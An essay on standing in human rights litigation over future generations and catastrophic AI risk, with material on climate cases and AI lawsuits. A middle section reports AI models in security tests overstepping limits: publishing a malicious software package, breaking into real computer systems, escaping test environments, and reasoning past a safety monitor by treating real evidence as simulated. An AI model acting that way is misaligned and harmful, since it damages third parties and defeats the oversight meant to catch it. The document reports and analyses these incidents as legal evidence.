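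The Committee accepted all sixteen children as victims without examining them one by one. It listed their claims together: asthma attacks that put some of them in hospital, repeated malaria, dengue, heatwaves, drought, floods, climate anxiety, and islands that may become uninhabitable within decades. The children only had to show prima facie, meaning on a first look at the case, that they had "personally experienced real and significant harm".

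The sixteen children's age helped them. The Committee said that climate change particularly affects children, both because of how they experience it and because it may affect them throughout their lives, and that states have heightened duties to protect them. It did not say that long exposure would be enough by itself, since all sixteen also relied on harm that had already begun. The Strasbourg Court later gave youth much less weight in the Austrian case, *Fliegenschnee*.

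The complaint failed because none of the children had gone to an Argentine court. Their lawyers argued that doing so would have been futile. They said a defence called *arraigo* would have shut out the fifteen who neither lived nor owned property in Argentina, and that suing in all five countries would have taken years. They also said that the Argentine action for environmental damage covered only existing local harm, so the children could not have used it to change policy to prevent future harm.

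The Committee answered that doubts about a remedy do not excuse people from trying it. The children had not cited a similar case in which an Argentine court turned away foreign claimants. Argentina had pointed to its broad standing rules, free legal aid for children and court fees of less than 50 US cents. The six young Portuguese applicants in *Duarte Agostinho* later lost against Portugal because they, too, had not first tried the domestic courts.

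The Committee's answer was fair to Sacchi, who could have sued at home, but harder on the children from the Marshall Islands, who would have had to sue on the other side of the world. Delay also harms children more than adults. Thunberg was 16 when she complained and 18 when the Committee rejected the case.

### Freedom after 2030

In *Neubauer*, decided in March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed young people to bring complaints about harm they had not yet suffered. The case combined four complaints about the country's climate law. The complainants included minors and adults, and Winter, a professor of public law at the University of Bremen, notes that some of them lived in Bangladesh and Nepal.

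The law set targets for cutting emissions only until 2030. The complainants argued that it allowed so many emissions before then that it left very little for later. The state would then have to restrict almost everything people do, since almost all of it causes emissions. The Court agreed that this could expose people to "serious losses of freedom", according to Climate Case Chart's *Neubauer et al. v. Germany*.

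The young complainants had standing because they could expect to live under those restrictions. They did not need medical certificates, even though the restrictions were about a decade away. The Court referred to the burden on "subsequent generations" but did not let anyone claim the rights of the unborn. *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act* (Bodle and Sina, 2021) explains that the constitutional right to protection from the dangers of climate change belongs to people alive now, for their lifetimes.

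The Court accepted the complainants' freedom claim but rejected their claim under the right to life, holding that the state has wide discretion in how it protects life and health and that the climate law stayed within that discretion. It ordered the legislature to set emissions targets for the years after 2030. Parliament also raised the 2030 target to a cut of at least 65 per cent from 1990 levels. The government later reversed parts of the new law, and Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens went back to court, according to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*.

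The argument about freedom depends on a limit to how much more carbon dioxide can be emitted, so that emissions the state permits today force it to impose stricter restrictions later. Few other dangers have such a limit. The argument also assumes that the claimant will be alive to suffer the restrictions, so it does not suit a danger that mainly threatens to kill people.

### Generations yet unborn in the Philippines

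In 1990, Filipino children and an environmental organisation, the Philippine Ecological Network, sued the government over logging in the country's rainforests. They wanted the environment department to cancel all existing timber licences, according to the Supreme Court's judgment in *Oposa vs. Factoran*. The children said they represented "their generation as well as generations yet unborn".

The trial court dismissed the case because it found the complaint too vague and could not identify the legal right at stake. The Supreme Court disagreed in July 1993. It held that the children could sue for themselves, for the rest of their generation and for later ones, because each generation has a responsibility to the next. According to R2HE Info, a website about the right to a healthy environment, the Court reasoned that the children were also carrying out that responsibility by asserting their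 own right.

The Supreme Court's words about later generations made no difference to the result in this case, usually called *Minors Oposa*, although lawyers often cite it as proof that the unborn can go to court. The Philippine constitution already protected the living children's right to a healthy environment, so they could have brought the same case without mentioning anyone else. The government had not disputed that they could represent a class, and the Court only allowed the case to continue, without cancelling any licences. The words about later generations would matter in a case about harm that would begin only after every living claimant had died, because no living person would have a right of her own to rely on.

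Other cases brought for future generations also rely largely on rights that living people have. Sulyok's *Transforming the Rule of Law* compares such cases across many courts and finds that they depend on five familiar requirements, including respect for human rights, non-discrimination and the ban on arbitrary government. Living claimants can usually invoke these requirements for themselves.

### The Maastricht Principles

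The boldest statement that future people have rights of their own comes from a group of experts, not from a court. Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023), in *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, argue that human rights treaties protect every member of the human family and contain no time limit. They define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". Several of the principles would make it much easier to get to court:

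- Future people count as victims if they face a substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk of a violation (Principle 29).
- A state is responsible from the moment it fails to act, so nobody has to wait for the harm (Principle 31).
- States must give victims and their representatives standing before courts and human rights bodies (Principle 30).
- Those who want to carry on a dangerous activity must prove that it is safe, and the burden grows with the scale and irreversibility of the threat (Principle 9).

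Under Principle 17, a state violates its obligations if it develops or uses AI systems that threaten future generations' full enjoyment of their human rights.

A court that applied the Maastricht Principles could hear almost any serious claim about future harm, but no court has to apply them, because they are not a treaty. Fifty-eight experts, including two members of the UN Human Rights Committee, endorsed them in a personal capacity. The drafters say that the principles both clarify existing law and develop it. The definition of a victim seems to develop the law, because it requires much less than the Human Rights Committee's imminence test or the Strasbourg Court's high-intensity exposure test. Several of the drafters have since defended the principles in the roughly 250-page *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues,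 2025).

### Future generations in the Inter-American system

In May 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right to a healthy climate in its opinion on the climate emergency, *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), also known as OC-32/25. Individuals hold this right, but it also has a collective side that protects the interest present and future generations share in a stable climate. The judges said that the basis of human rights extends beyond people alive today to "humanity as a legal and moral community that endures over time", as quoted in ELAW's *Emergencia climática y derechos humanos, Opinión consultiva AO 32/25* (2026).

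The Court encouraged states to create broad forms of standing that do not require claimants to show a personal interest or that they are personally affected. States may keep stricter rules for individual lawsuits, but their judges should apply them flexibly and consider how exposed and vulnerable the claimant is. The Court also told governments to promote ways of including the interests of future generations in climate policy.

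This advice concerns national law and does not let anyone bring a case to the Inter-American Court itself on behalf of the unborn. Vásquez Torreblanca (2025), in *Symposium on Advisory Opinion AO-32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, thinks the opinion turned fairness between generations from an abstract principle into a binding criterion. That seems right for the content of climate policy but too strong for standing, on which the Court mostly gave advice.

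In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernandez López*, Hernandez López (2025), the Court's president, dissented from the majority's recognition of Nature as a holder of rights. She argued that the Court can act only if there is an identifiable victim, and that the *actio popularis* cannot be carried over from national law to the regional system. Future people fit the American Convention's definition of a person better than a river does, because they will be human beings. But no one can identify them yet, so her reasoning would exclude them too unless the Court treated a whole group as the victim.

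### The argument for suing on behalf of the unborn

These sources suggest an argument for letting a living person represent people who do not yet exist:

1. People will live after us and will have human rights.
2. What a state does or fails to do now can violate those rights later.
3. A state that can foresee this has a duty now to prevent it.
4. The duty offers little protection if nobody can enforce it in time.
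5. The unborn cannot go to court, and by the time they can, it may be too late.
6. The law already lets representatives act for people who cannot act for themselves, such as infants.

If all six premises are true, there is a good case for letting someone enforce the duty now.

Critics of the third premise object that nobody has the rights in question yet. A person who will be born in 2150 does not exist, so it is unclear how a state can owe her anything today. But suppose a man hides a bomb under a school, set to explode in a hundred years. None of the children it will kill has been born, yet the police should obviously stop him, partly for those children's sake.

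The example of a bomb that will kill people not yet born shows that people can have duties concerning others who do not exist yet. But the European Convention requires a victim, and the example does not establish that there is one before the explosion. The Maastricht Principles address this problem by treating the state's failure to act as the violation. Inheritance law offers a better precedent, because courts in some countries can appoint someone to represent the unborn beneficiaries of a trust. However, those courts have a specific power to do so, which neither the Convention nor the Optional Protocol provides.

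The second premise runs into the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Which people are born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive a child. A major policy on energy or transport changes both, so after a century or two none of the people alive would have existed without it. A woman born in 2150 into a hot, poor country may have a life that is hard but still worth living. She cannot say that she would have been better off if her government had cut emissions in 2026, because then she would never have been born.

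One reply is that a state can violate a person's rights without making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If the woman has no safe water, she lacks something she is entitled to, however she came to exist. This is plausible, although a critic can answer that no earlier policy could have given *her* safe water. Another reply is that the right belongs to a group, such as a people or humanity, which stays the same whoever its members turn out to be. The Maastricht definition includes groups and peoples, and the Inter-American Court's idea of an enduring community could serve the same purpose.

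Neither reply is needed for living children. Sacchi already exists, and no policy adopted now can change who she is. Her lawyers therefore had good reason to base the case on what had happened to the sixteen children, though they also spoke of future generations.

Someone who accepts all six premises must still decide who should represent the unborn. The unborn cannot instruct or dismiss a lawyer as an ordinary client can, and their interests may conflict with one another. People in 2060 might benefit from cheap energy that makes life worse for people in 2200. In a case about a new technology, a campaign group could claim to be protecting future people from disaster while a company claimed to be protecting their access to new medicines, and the court could not ask future people which was right.

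The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations propose ombudspersons, guardians or trustees to represent future generations, with their independence guaranteed by the state. A government might still appoint somebody unlikely to sue it. Courts could instead decide which organisations may bring claims, as the Strasbourg Court does in climate cases. It allows such claims partly because climate change shifts burdens between generations, but the organisations must also act for living people who face specific threats.

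Children could also be claimants, and the Maastricht Principles describe them as especially close to future generations. But their interests may differ from those of future generations, because a policy that works well until 2100 and then fails disastrously might suit today's teenagers very well.

These objections are less of a problem for a parliament than for a human rights court. A parliament can create a guardian and tell her to enforce certain duties without deciding whether the unborn have rights. A court that may hear only victims must first decide whether people who do not exist can be victims.

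### A danger that would prevent the claimants from existing

The argument for suing on behalf of the unborn assumes that they will be born. Human extinction, whether from nuclear war, an engineered disease or an AI system that nobody can control, would make that assumption false. Later generations would have no complaint about extinction in any case, because they would never exist to hold rights if it happened and would not have suffered from it if it did not.

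Oddly, a government would then violate its descendants' rights by leaving them a poisoned planet, but not by leaving no descendants at all. The Maastricht definition leads to the same result because it covers only generations that "will exist". The principle on AI therefore applies more easily to a system that would leave future people poor or oppressed than to one that would prevent them from being born.

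Some people not yet born could have a claim. If the catastrophe came in 2050, it would kill children born in 2035, and a representative could speak for them now. A representative could also speak for the descendants of any survivors.

Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent of humanity, because it would also destroy the whole future. Many people share this view, but it concerns how bad extinction would be and does not identify anyone whose rights extinction would violate. The idea of humanity as an enduring community is more useful in court, because that community exists today and extinction would end it. The Inter-American Court developed this idea only for the climate and has not explained who could sue on the community's behalf.

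People who are already alive have the simplest claim. Extinction would kill them too, so they can rely on their own right to life without any theory about the unborn. Children have a somewhat stronger claim, since a danger that could arrive at any time in the next sixty years is more likely to arrive in their lifetimes than in their grandparents'. But *Sacchi* gives them limited support, because its complainants could point to asthma, malaria and floods, while a child who fears a catastrophe that has not begun has no comparable harm to show.

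## Who could be a victim of catastrophic AI risk before any harm

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have asked the Strasbourg Court or the Human Rights Committee to find that a state violated the right to life by doing too little about catastrophic AI risk. The known claims are against companies, mostly in American courts. One of them tested whether a person may sue over AI dangers that everyone around him also faces.

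### An ordinary resident

In May 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, sued OpenAI to stop it from offering its products in the state until it had adequate safeguards. He wrote in his Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, that OpenAI should have to demonstrate safety measures it had itself called for. OpenAI replied that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to the legal news service MLex (2025).

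In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint because Hunt lacked standing:

- A future injury must be "certainly impending". Hunt had said only that AI could or might disrupt jobs, tourism, culture and government.
- He had not shown that these risks would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii.
- His expertise and his campaigning did not give him a personal stake.
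- An order against OpenAI would not remove the danger, because other companies could continue to offer similar systems.

The court also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in which a Californian judge had dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity and reminded the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The court let Hunt try again, and he filed an amended complaint and asked for an injunction. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), OpenAI answered that possible future harms were still not an injury.

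A European resident who complained about her own government would avoid some of these problems. In climate cases, the Strasbourg Court holds each state responsible for its own share of a danger, whatever other states do. It also accepted in *Zakharov* that people can be victims of a measure that affects almost everyone. But she would face Hunt's first problem, because under the test from *Tauira* she would need reasonable and convincing evidence that her government's lack of precautions makes harm to her probable.

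The Court might instead apply its high-intensity exposure test, although it designed that test for the climate. The resident would find one of the test's two conditions easier to meet than the Swiss women did, because they could stay indoors and use air conditioning, whereas nobody can adapt to an event that kills people everywhere. But she would fail the other condition, because the intensity of her exposure depends on the likelihood of the catastrophe, which she cannot prove.

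Even a small probability could matter. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year as roughly the most that a hazardous site should impose on a member of the public. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a hundred years, spread evenly over that period, gives each resident about the same annual risk. But nobody can calculate that 1 per cent from past cases, as engineers can when they estimate how often a chemical tank fails.

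If someone complained to the Human Rights Committee about catastrophic AI risk, the number of people at risk would not count against them. But they would fail the imminence test, because their right to life is not yet impaired and no existing law, decision or practice is about to impair it. The Committee could also refuse to settle a scientific dispute, as it did in *Bordes*.

The best new evidence for an applicant would be an official finding that a particular kind of system might well cause mass deaths and that regulators lacked the power to stop it. The Torres Strait islanders had a government agency's report about the threat to their islands. A decision to license a dangerous system would also help, because the applicant could then complain about something the state did on a particular date.

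### People whom AI has already harmed

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. They allege that the company had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for planning gun violence but did not tell the authorities. *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (Axios, 2026) describes another case, in which a father sued Google over his son's death. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself.

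If people like these complained about a state, they would have little trouble establishing victim status. An injured pupil is a direct victim, and a bereaved parent is an indirect one. Canada accepts complaints to the Human Rights Committee, so the Tumbler Ridge families could complain there once they had tried the Canadian courts. They would still have to show that better regulation might have prevented the shooting.

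The difficulty is that their complaint would concern Canada's failure to make companies report violent users, and the Committee could decide it without considering whether a more advanced system might one day kill millions.

A small disaster can lead to a broad ruling. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, including nine of the applicant's relatives. The Strasbourg Court held that states must have rules for licensing, operating and supervising dangerous activities. Survivors of a limited accident in which an AI system escaped human control could use that case to challenge the whole system of regulation, including its failure to prevent something worse. They would be by far the strongest claimants, but their claim depends on an accident that kills people and still leaves the courts able to function.

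AI models also broke into several organisations' computers in 2026. A company can complain to the European Court of Human Rights about interference with its own property, but it cannot bring a right-to-life claim.

### A patient who depends on a hospital

In June 2024, criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, a company that ran blood tests for several London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Someone who needs dialysis three times a week at a hospital with poorly protected computers is therefore more exposed to harm from a cyberattack than most people.

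She could support a claim with medical records, an audit that found the weaknesses, and evidence of earlier attacks on the same hospital. In Strasbourg she could rely on *Hardy and Maile*, in which the Court accepted that Article 8 applied to people who might be exposed to danger from gas terminals. The government would reply that no attack was likely, or that the hospital had paper records and another hospital could treat her. If it proved the second point, she would not meet the requirement of a pressing need for individual protection.

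She would have to show the Committee that an attack was imminent. A single weakness in the software would probably not be enough. A series of attacks on similar hospitals, together with the authorities' repeated failure to repair the weakness, might count as an "established practice" under the imminence test.

A patient who relies on a hospital vulnerable to cyberattack has the best chance of anyone who has not yet suffered harm. If she wins, though, the state can comply by repairing the hospital's computers and paying for a backup. To extend her case to the companies that build advanced AI, she would have to prove that their systems make attacks so much more frequent or powerful that no hospital can defend itself. Because that claim concerns the whole country, she would lose much of the advantage her illness gave her.

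### Children and employees

After *Fliegenschnee*, a child could not qualify as a victim in Strasbourg just because she will live with the danger for longer than an adult. Youth may also matter less for AI than for the climate. If dangerous systems arrive within ten years, an eight-year-old girl and her grandmother will probably both be alive to face them. The girl's age makes a large difference only if the danger will last for many decades, and then she will find it harder to argue that it is imminent.

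She would therefore fail on the same points as the adult resident. If she proved that a chatbot had already injured her, she would count as a victim of that injury but not of the wider risk.

An employee of an AI company may know far more about the danger than the resident, but that knowledge does not make her more exposed to it than anyone else, and neither body accepts expertise in place of a personal effect. Like Hunt, she would have only a well-informed objection to public policy. Evidence of a hazard specific to her workplace could change that, but a catastrophe would also affect people outside it.

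An engineer who lost her job for revealing a serious danger could, however, be a victim in a different complaint. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), a nurse lost her job after she reported poor care at a home for elderly people, and the Strasbourg Court held that the German courts had failed to protect her freedom of expression. In the engineer's case, the Court would decide whether she was entitled to speak, not whether the government was doing enough about AI. But if it ruled for her, other employees would have less to fear from giving evidence in someone else's case.

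### Whether hidden models resemble secret surveillance

An ordinary resident might also invoke *Klass* and *Zakharov*, in which people could complain about secret surveillance without proving that anyone had spied on them. AI companies also keep powerful systems secret. In September 2026, Anthropic, a leading American developer, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers models that had broken into other organisations' computers. One was an unreleased research model about as capable as the company's most advanced named model in the study.

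The resident can argue that, like Zakharov, she cannot prove her risk because others hold the evidence. If national law gives her no way to learn what the AI systems can do, she faces a gap in remedies similar to the one that helped him qualify as a victim.

But two differences make the analogy weak. In the surveillance cases, the state ran or authorised the secret system. Here a private company keeps the secret, and the resident complains that the state has not intervened. That difference would be smaller if a government agency had tested a hidden model and withheld the results. Even then, unlike the surveillance in *Klass*, a model on a company's server does not make people communicate less freely or otherwise restrict their lives. The residents who objected to French nuclear tests in *Tauira* also faced official secrecy, but the Commission still required detailed evidence from them.

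The analogy is much stronger for a complaint that a government secretly uses AI to read people's messages. That would be a surveillance case like Zakharov's, and the use of AI would not affect victim status.

Secrecy about a danger can also support a narrower claim to information. In *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the Strasbourg Court ruled for a former soldier who had taken part in chemical weapons tests and had no effective procedure for finding out how the tests might have affected his health. He had already been exposed to the chemicals, so the case only partly supports a claim by someone who fears an AI system she has never encountered.

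### The evidence a claimant could file now

The outcome for a claimant who has not yet suffered harm depends heavily on the evidence. The Anthropic assessment describes four incidents, all during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' task was to find a piece of secret information inside a simulated network that was meant to have no internet access, but the testers had mistakenly left it connected.

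In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

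A claimant could rely on several of the findings:

- Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.
- Its tests before release had not warned it of a problem this serious.
- When it recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time.
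- A monitor designed to catch reckless behaviour would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real.

A government could cite the same document to show that the models were pursuing their assigned tasks, did not hide what they had done, and did not work with other models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and it had switched off its normal safeguards for the tests. Most importantly, nobody died in the incidents. They show that a developer can misjudge and fail to contain its own models, but a court would need much more evidence to conclude that such failures will probably kill people on a large scale.

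Anthropic has also changed its account. It first reported three of the incidents in July 2026 and treated them mainly as operational failures. By September it had found a fourth and decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently. Its findings should carry more weight with a court than a company's report on itself, whichever side they favour.

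Two other incidents would help a claimant show that the problem extends beyond one company's tests. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Because a government body reported this incident, Britain could not easily argue in court that it did not know such behaviour was possible.

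The claimant could also file *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. Its signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the American government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

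The letter is good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously and that the means of slowing AI development do not yet exist. It contains no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The signatories asked for the ability to slow development if that became necessary, and a government could describe this request as prudent planning for an uncertain future.

Applicants could also cite the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain, the United States, China and more than twenty other countries signed in November 2023. It recognised that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That makes it hard for those governments to call the danger imaginary, but the declaration describes only a possible harm, and Hunt's complaint failed because the harm it alleged was only possible.

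### The dissent and the comparison with climate science

In a 2022 survey, more than a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite the survey in support of regulation but accept that there is no scientific consensus about the probability of human extinction. They write that most experts who warn about extinction say the risk is unclear rather than high.

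Others think the concern is exaggerated or premature. John McGinnis, a legal scholar discussed by Druzin and colleagues, argues that AI's benefits are certain while the existential risk is disputed, so regulation aimed at that risk should wait until regulators know more. Castro and McLaughlin warn that precautionary rules based on exaggerated fears would obstruct useful technology. Forecasts of when AI will surpass human experts in most fields differ by more than a decade. People who expect slower progress can accept that such systems would be dangerous but deny that the danger is imminent.

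The Swiss association had a much easier task in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. It could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports summarise thousands of studies and whose main conclusions governments approve line by line. The judges had temperature records, statistics on heat deaths, and estimates of how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit. The parties disagreed about what Switzerland had to do and whom its failures affected, but they did not seriously dispute that climate change was dangerous.

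The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official scientific assessment of AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and about thirty countries supported it. Its first edition, in January 2025, recorded that experts disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI. A claimant who filed the report would therefore also be giving the court evidence of that disagreement.

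A claimant would have to speculate less about some catastrophic AI risks than about an AI takeover of the world, which has never happened. For example, the incidents of 2026 are direct evidence that AI models can break into real computer systems, so a claimant who fears a large cyberattack has to predict a more damaging version of something that has already happened. A cyberattack claim also has an obvious group of potential victims, such as hospital patients, and a court could examine it without taking a position on human extinction.

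### The scholarly case for a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues' article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law* is the fullest legal argument that states already have a duty to regulate AI's existential risk. They start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. They then argue that human rights bodies interpret the right to life to cover grave but uncertain threats. The Human Rights Committee has said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and the Strasbourg Court requires them to regulate dangerous activities before anyone dies. They conclude that states must regulate both private and public AI developers.

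Much of this seems right about what states owe. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a guide to applying those treaties to AI, likewise says that states may have to adopt and enforce legislation to make rights effective. Wadud (2024) finds a liberal "foreseeable risk" standard for the right to life in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, although the Court decided that case under Article 8.

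Druzin and colleagues are too optimistic about access to human rights tribunals. They say that these tribunals give litigants a forum that other areas of international law lack, and compare the prospects for AI with climate litigation. But a tribunal that can hear complaints about the right to life can still refuse a particular complainant. The Strasbourg cases they cite on dangerous activities mostly involved people near a physical hazard, such as a rubbish tip or a reservoir. The islanders in *Billy*, which they also cite, had already suffered floods, and still lost on the right to life. Their view that a state is responsible for dangers that spread from its territory to people abroad follows the Inter-American Court, but the Strasbourg Court rejected that approach in *Duarte Agostinho*.

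The precautionary principle could help claimants if it changed when they had to prove their case. If the Committee admitted arguable complaints and examined the evidence afterwards, as the residents' lawyer proposed in *Bordes*, a claimant could use the principle to argue that scientific uncertainty did not excuse the state. Under the present approach, the same uncertainty prevents her from qualifying as a victim, so the Committee does not consider what the state should have done about it.

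### A British association, from the national courts to Strasbourg

Organisations have also started to sue. On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits sued five AI companies in San Francisco. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, The Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen. Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026) lists the defendants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to halt the development and release of new models until the companies deal with potentially catastrophic risks.

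The four nonprofits may get further than Hunt did because they sued in a California state court, which is not bound by the federal limits on standing that defeated him. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) finds their evidence that AI systems evade safety controls credible but their claims about existential threats speculative. Even if they win, the case will not establish what any government owes its residents, because the defendants are companies.

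Suppose instead that a British association complains that the United Kingdom has no adequate law to prevent an AI catastrophe. The United Kingdom is a natural example because Google DeepMind is based in London and the country's AI Security Institute tests other companies' models.

The association would first have to find a claim that a British court can hear. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on Convention rights in British courts, but it excludes complaints that the government failed to propose a law or that Parliament failed to pass one. The association therefore could not use the Act to demand new AI legislation. It would instead have to challenge a minister or regulator who had refused to use existing powers.

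The association would have to meet the Human Rights Act's victim rule, which refers to Article 34 of the Convention. The Swiss association had standing without being a victim in the ordinary sense, so a British judge might conclude that a similar association is not a victim under the Act. To reduce this risk, the association could bring the claim together with a patient or someone else who is unusually exposed. It could also seek ordinary judicial review, which requires only a "sufficient interest", but it would then have to rely mainly on British administrative law rather than on the right to life.

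The association should appeal as far as it can. After *Duarte Agostinho*, the Strasbourg Court is unlikely to accept the newness of the problem as a reason for bypassing the British courts. If the state's only failure is that it has not legislated, the association can argue that no British remedy exists, and that argument will be more convincing if a British court has already said so. The association has four months from the final British decision to apply to Strasbourg.

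Jurisdiction should not be a problem as long as the association represents people in Britain. Its case would be strongest for models that companies develop or offer there. A complaint about a model that a company trains and keeps in California would raise the question of what Britain could realistically do about it.

The case would probably fail in Strasbourg on standing. The association can register in Britain, write the protection of human life into its statutes and recruit members with relevant expertise. But in *Cannavacciuolo* the Court confined its rule for associations to climate change unless "special considerations" justify another exception. To show such considerations, the association could point out that the harm would be irreversible and would fall on later generations as well as this one, that the evidence is too technical for most individuals to assemble, and that the people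 at risk cannot qualify as victims on their own.

The government would answer that the Court had much more support for its climate rule, including settled science and environmental treaties. It would add that the association cannot identify anyone who faces a "specific threat", because it claims that everybody is threatened. The association could reply by describing groups such as hospital patients, as the Swiss association described older women. That would improve its chances, but the case would then be more about cyberattacks and less about extinction.

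Even if the Court granted the association standing, the right to life would apply only if the association showed a real and imminent risk to the lives of the people it represented. It might do better under Article 8, as the Swiss association did, because a serious threat to health and well-being can be enough there.

British policy documents would help both sides. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI and that people may suffer harm without redress. It also objected that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. But it concentrated on discrimination, privacy and remedies, and it credited the government with important steps on national security risks. The committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers,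 and gave ministers two months to reply (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026).

In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". He has also introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that bills of this kind rarely become law. The association could cite the bill as proof that the government had a concrete proposal before it and did not act. The government could reply that the bill shows elected politicians were already debating the matter. The Strasbourg Court usually prefers to leave such questions to them.

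Two other routes are narrower. A British association could not repeat the Swiss association's success under Article 6 unless the law imposed a duty to reduce AI risk, comparable to the Swiss emissions target. But it could ask the AI Security Institute for its reports on dangerous incidents. If the authorities refused, the association might be a victim in its own right, although they would probably plead national security.

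Time may be the greatest problem. The Swiss case took more than seven years. The Strasbourg Court can order interim measures while a case is pending, but normally only when irreparable harm is imminent. To obtain them, the association would have to prove quickly, at the start of the case, that such harm is imminent, which is the difficult part of its case.

### When the developer is in the United States or China

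Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, whose governments have the most power to control them. Neither country belongs to the Convention or accepts complaints to the Human Rights Committee. The table compares the two with three countries that host other important AI companies.

| State | Complaints to the Human Rights Committee | Regional complaints by individuals |
|---|---|---|
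| United States | No. It has joined the Covenant but not the Optional Protocol | Inter-American Commission on Human Rights |
| China | No. It signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it | None |
| United Kingdom | No. It has joined the Covenant but not the Optional Protocol | Strasbourg Court |
| France | Yes | Strasbourg Court |
| Canada | Yes | Inter-American Commission on Human Rights |

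A French resident can thus choose between two bodies, which a British resident cannot do. But the French resident can bring a complaint to either body only against France. Under *Duarte Agostinho*, she could not complain in Strasbourg about Britain's failure to control a company in London, let alone about American failures.

A claimant could complain that France does not protect her from foreign AI. Her claim would differ from a climate claim because every state emits greenhouse gases and can cut its own emissions, whereas a country with no advanced AI developers contributes little to the source of the danger. Such a country can set conditions for foreign models on its market, strengthen its hospitals and power stations, and press other governments to act, but these measures might not stop a system that had escaped control in another country. The less a state can do, the harder it is to show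 that its inaction put the claimant's life at risk.

The one regional procedure for complaints about the United States is a petition to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a body of the Organization of American States, under the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man. A person or a recognised organisation may petition on behalf of others, so a recognised organisation that works on AI risk could petition without being a victim itself, but somebody must still be a victim. In *Metropolitan Nature Reserve v. Panama* (2003), the Commission rejected a petition on behalf of all the citizens of Panama because it did not identify individual victims.

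The Commission was also cautious about an early climate petition, which Sheila Watt-Cloutier and other Inuit from Canada and Alaska filed against the United States in 2005. It declined to process the petition the following year because they had not provided enough information to show a possible violation. The Commission would probably respond the same way to a petition about AI unless it named people in particular danger. The petitioners would also have to try the American courts first, where the standing rules that stopped Hunt would apply. If they succeeded before the Commission, it could issue recommendations, which the United States does not regard as binding.

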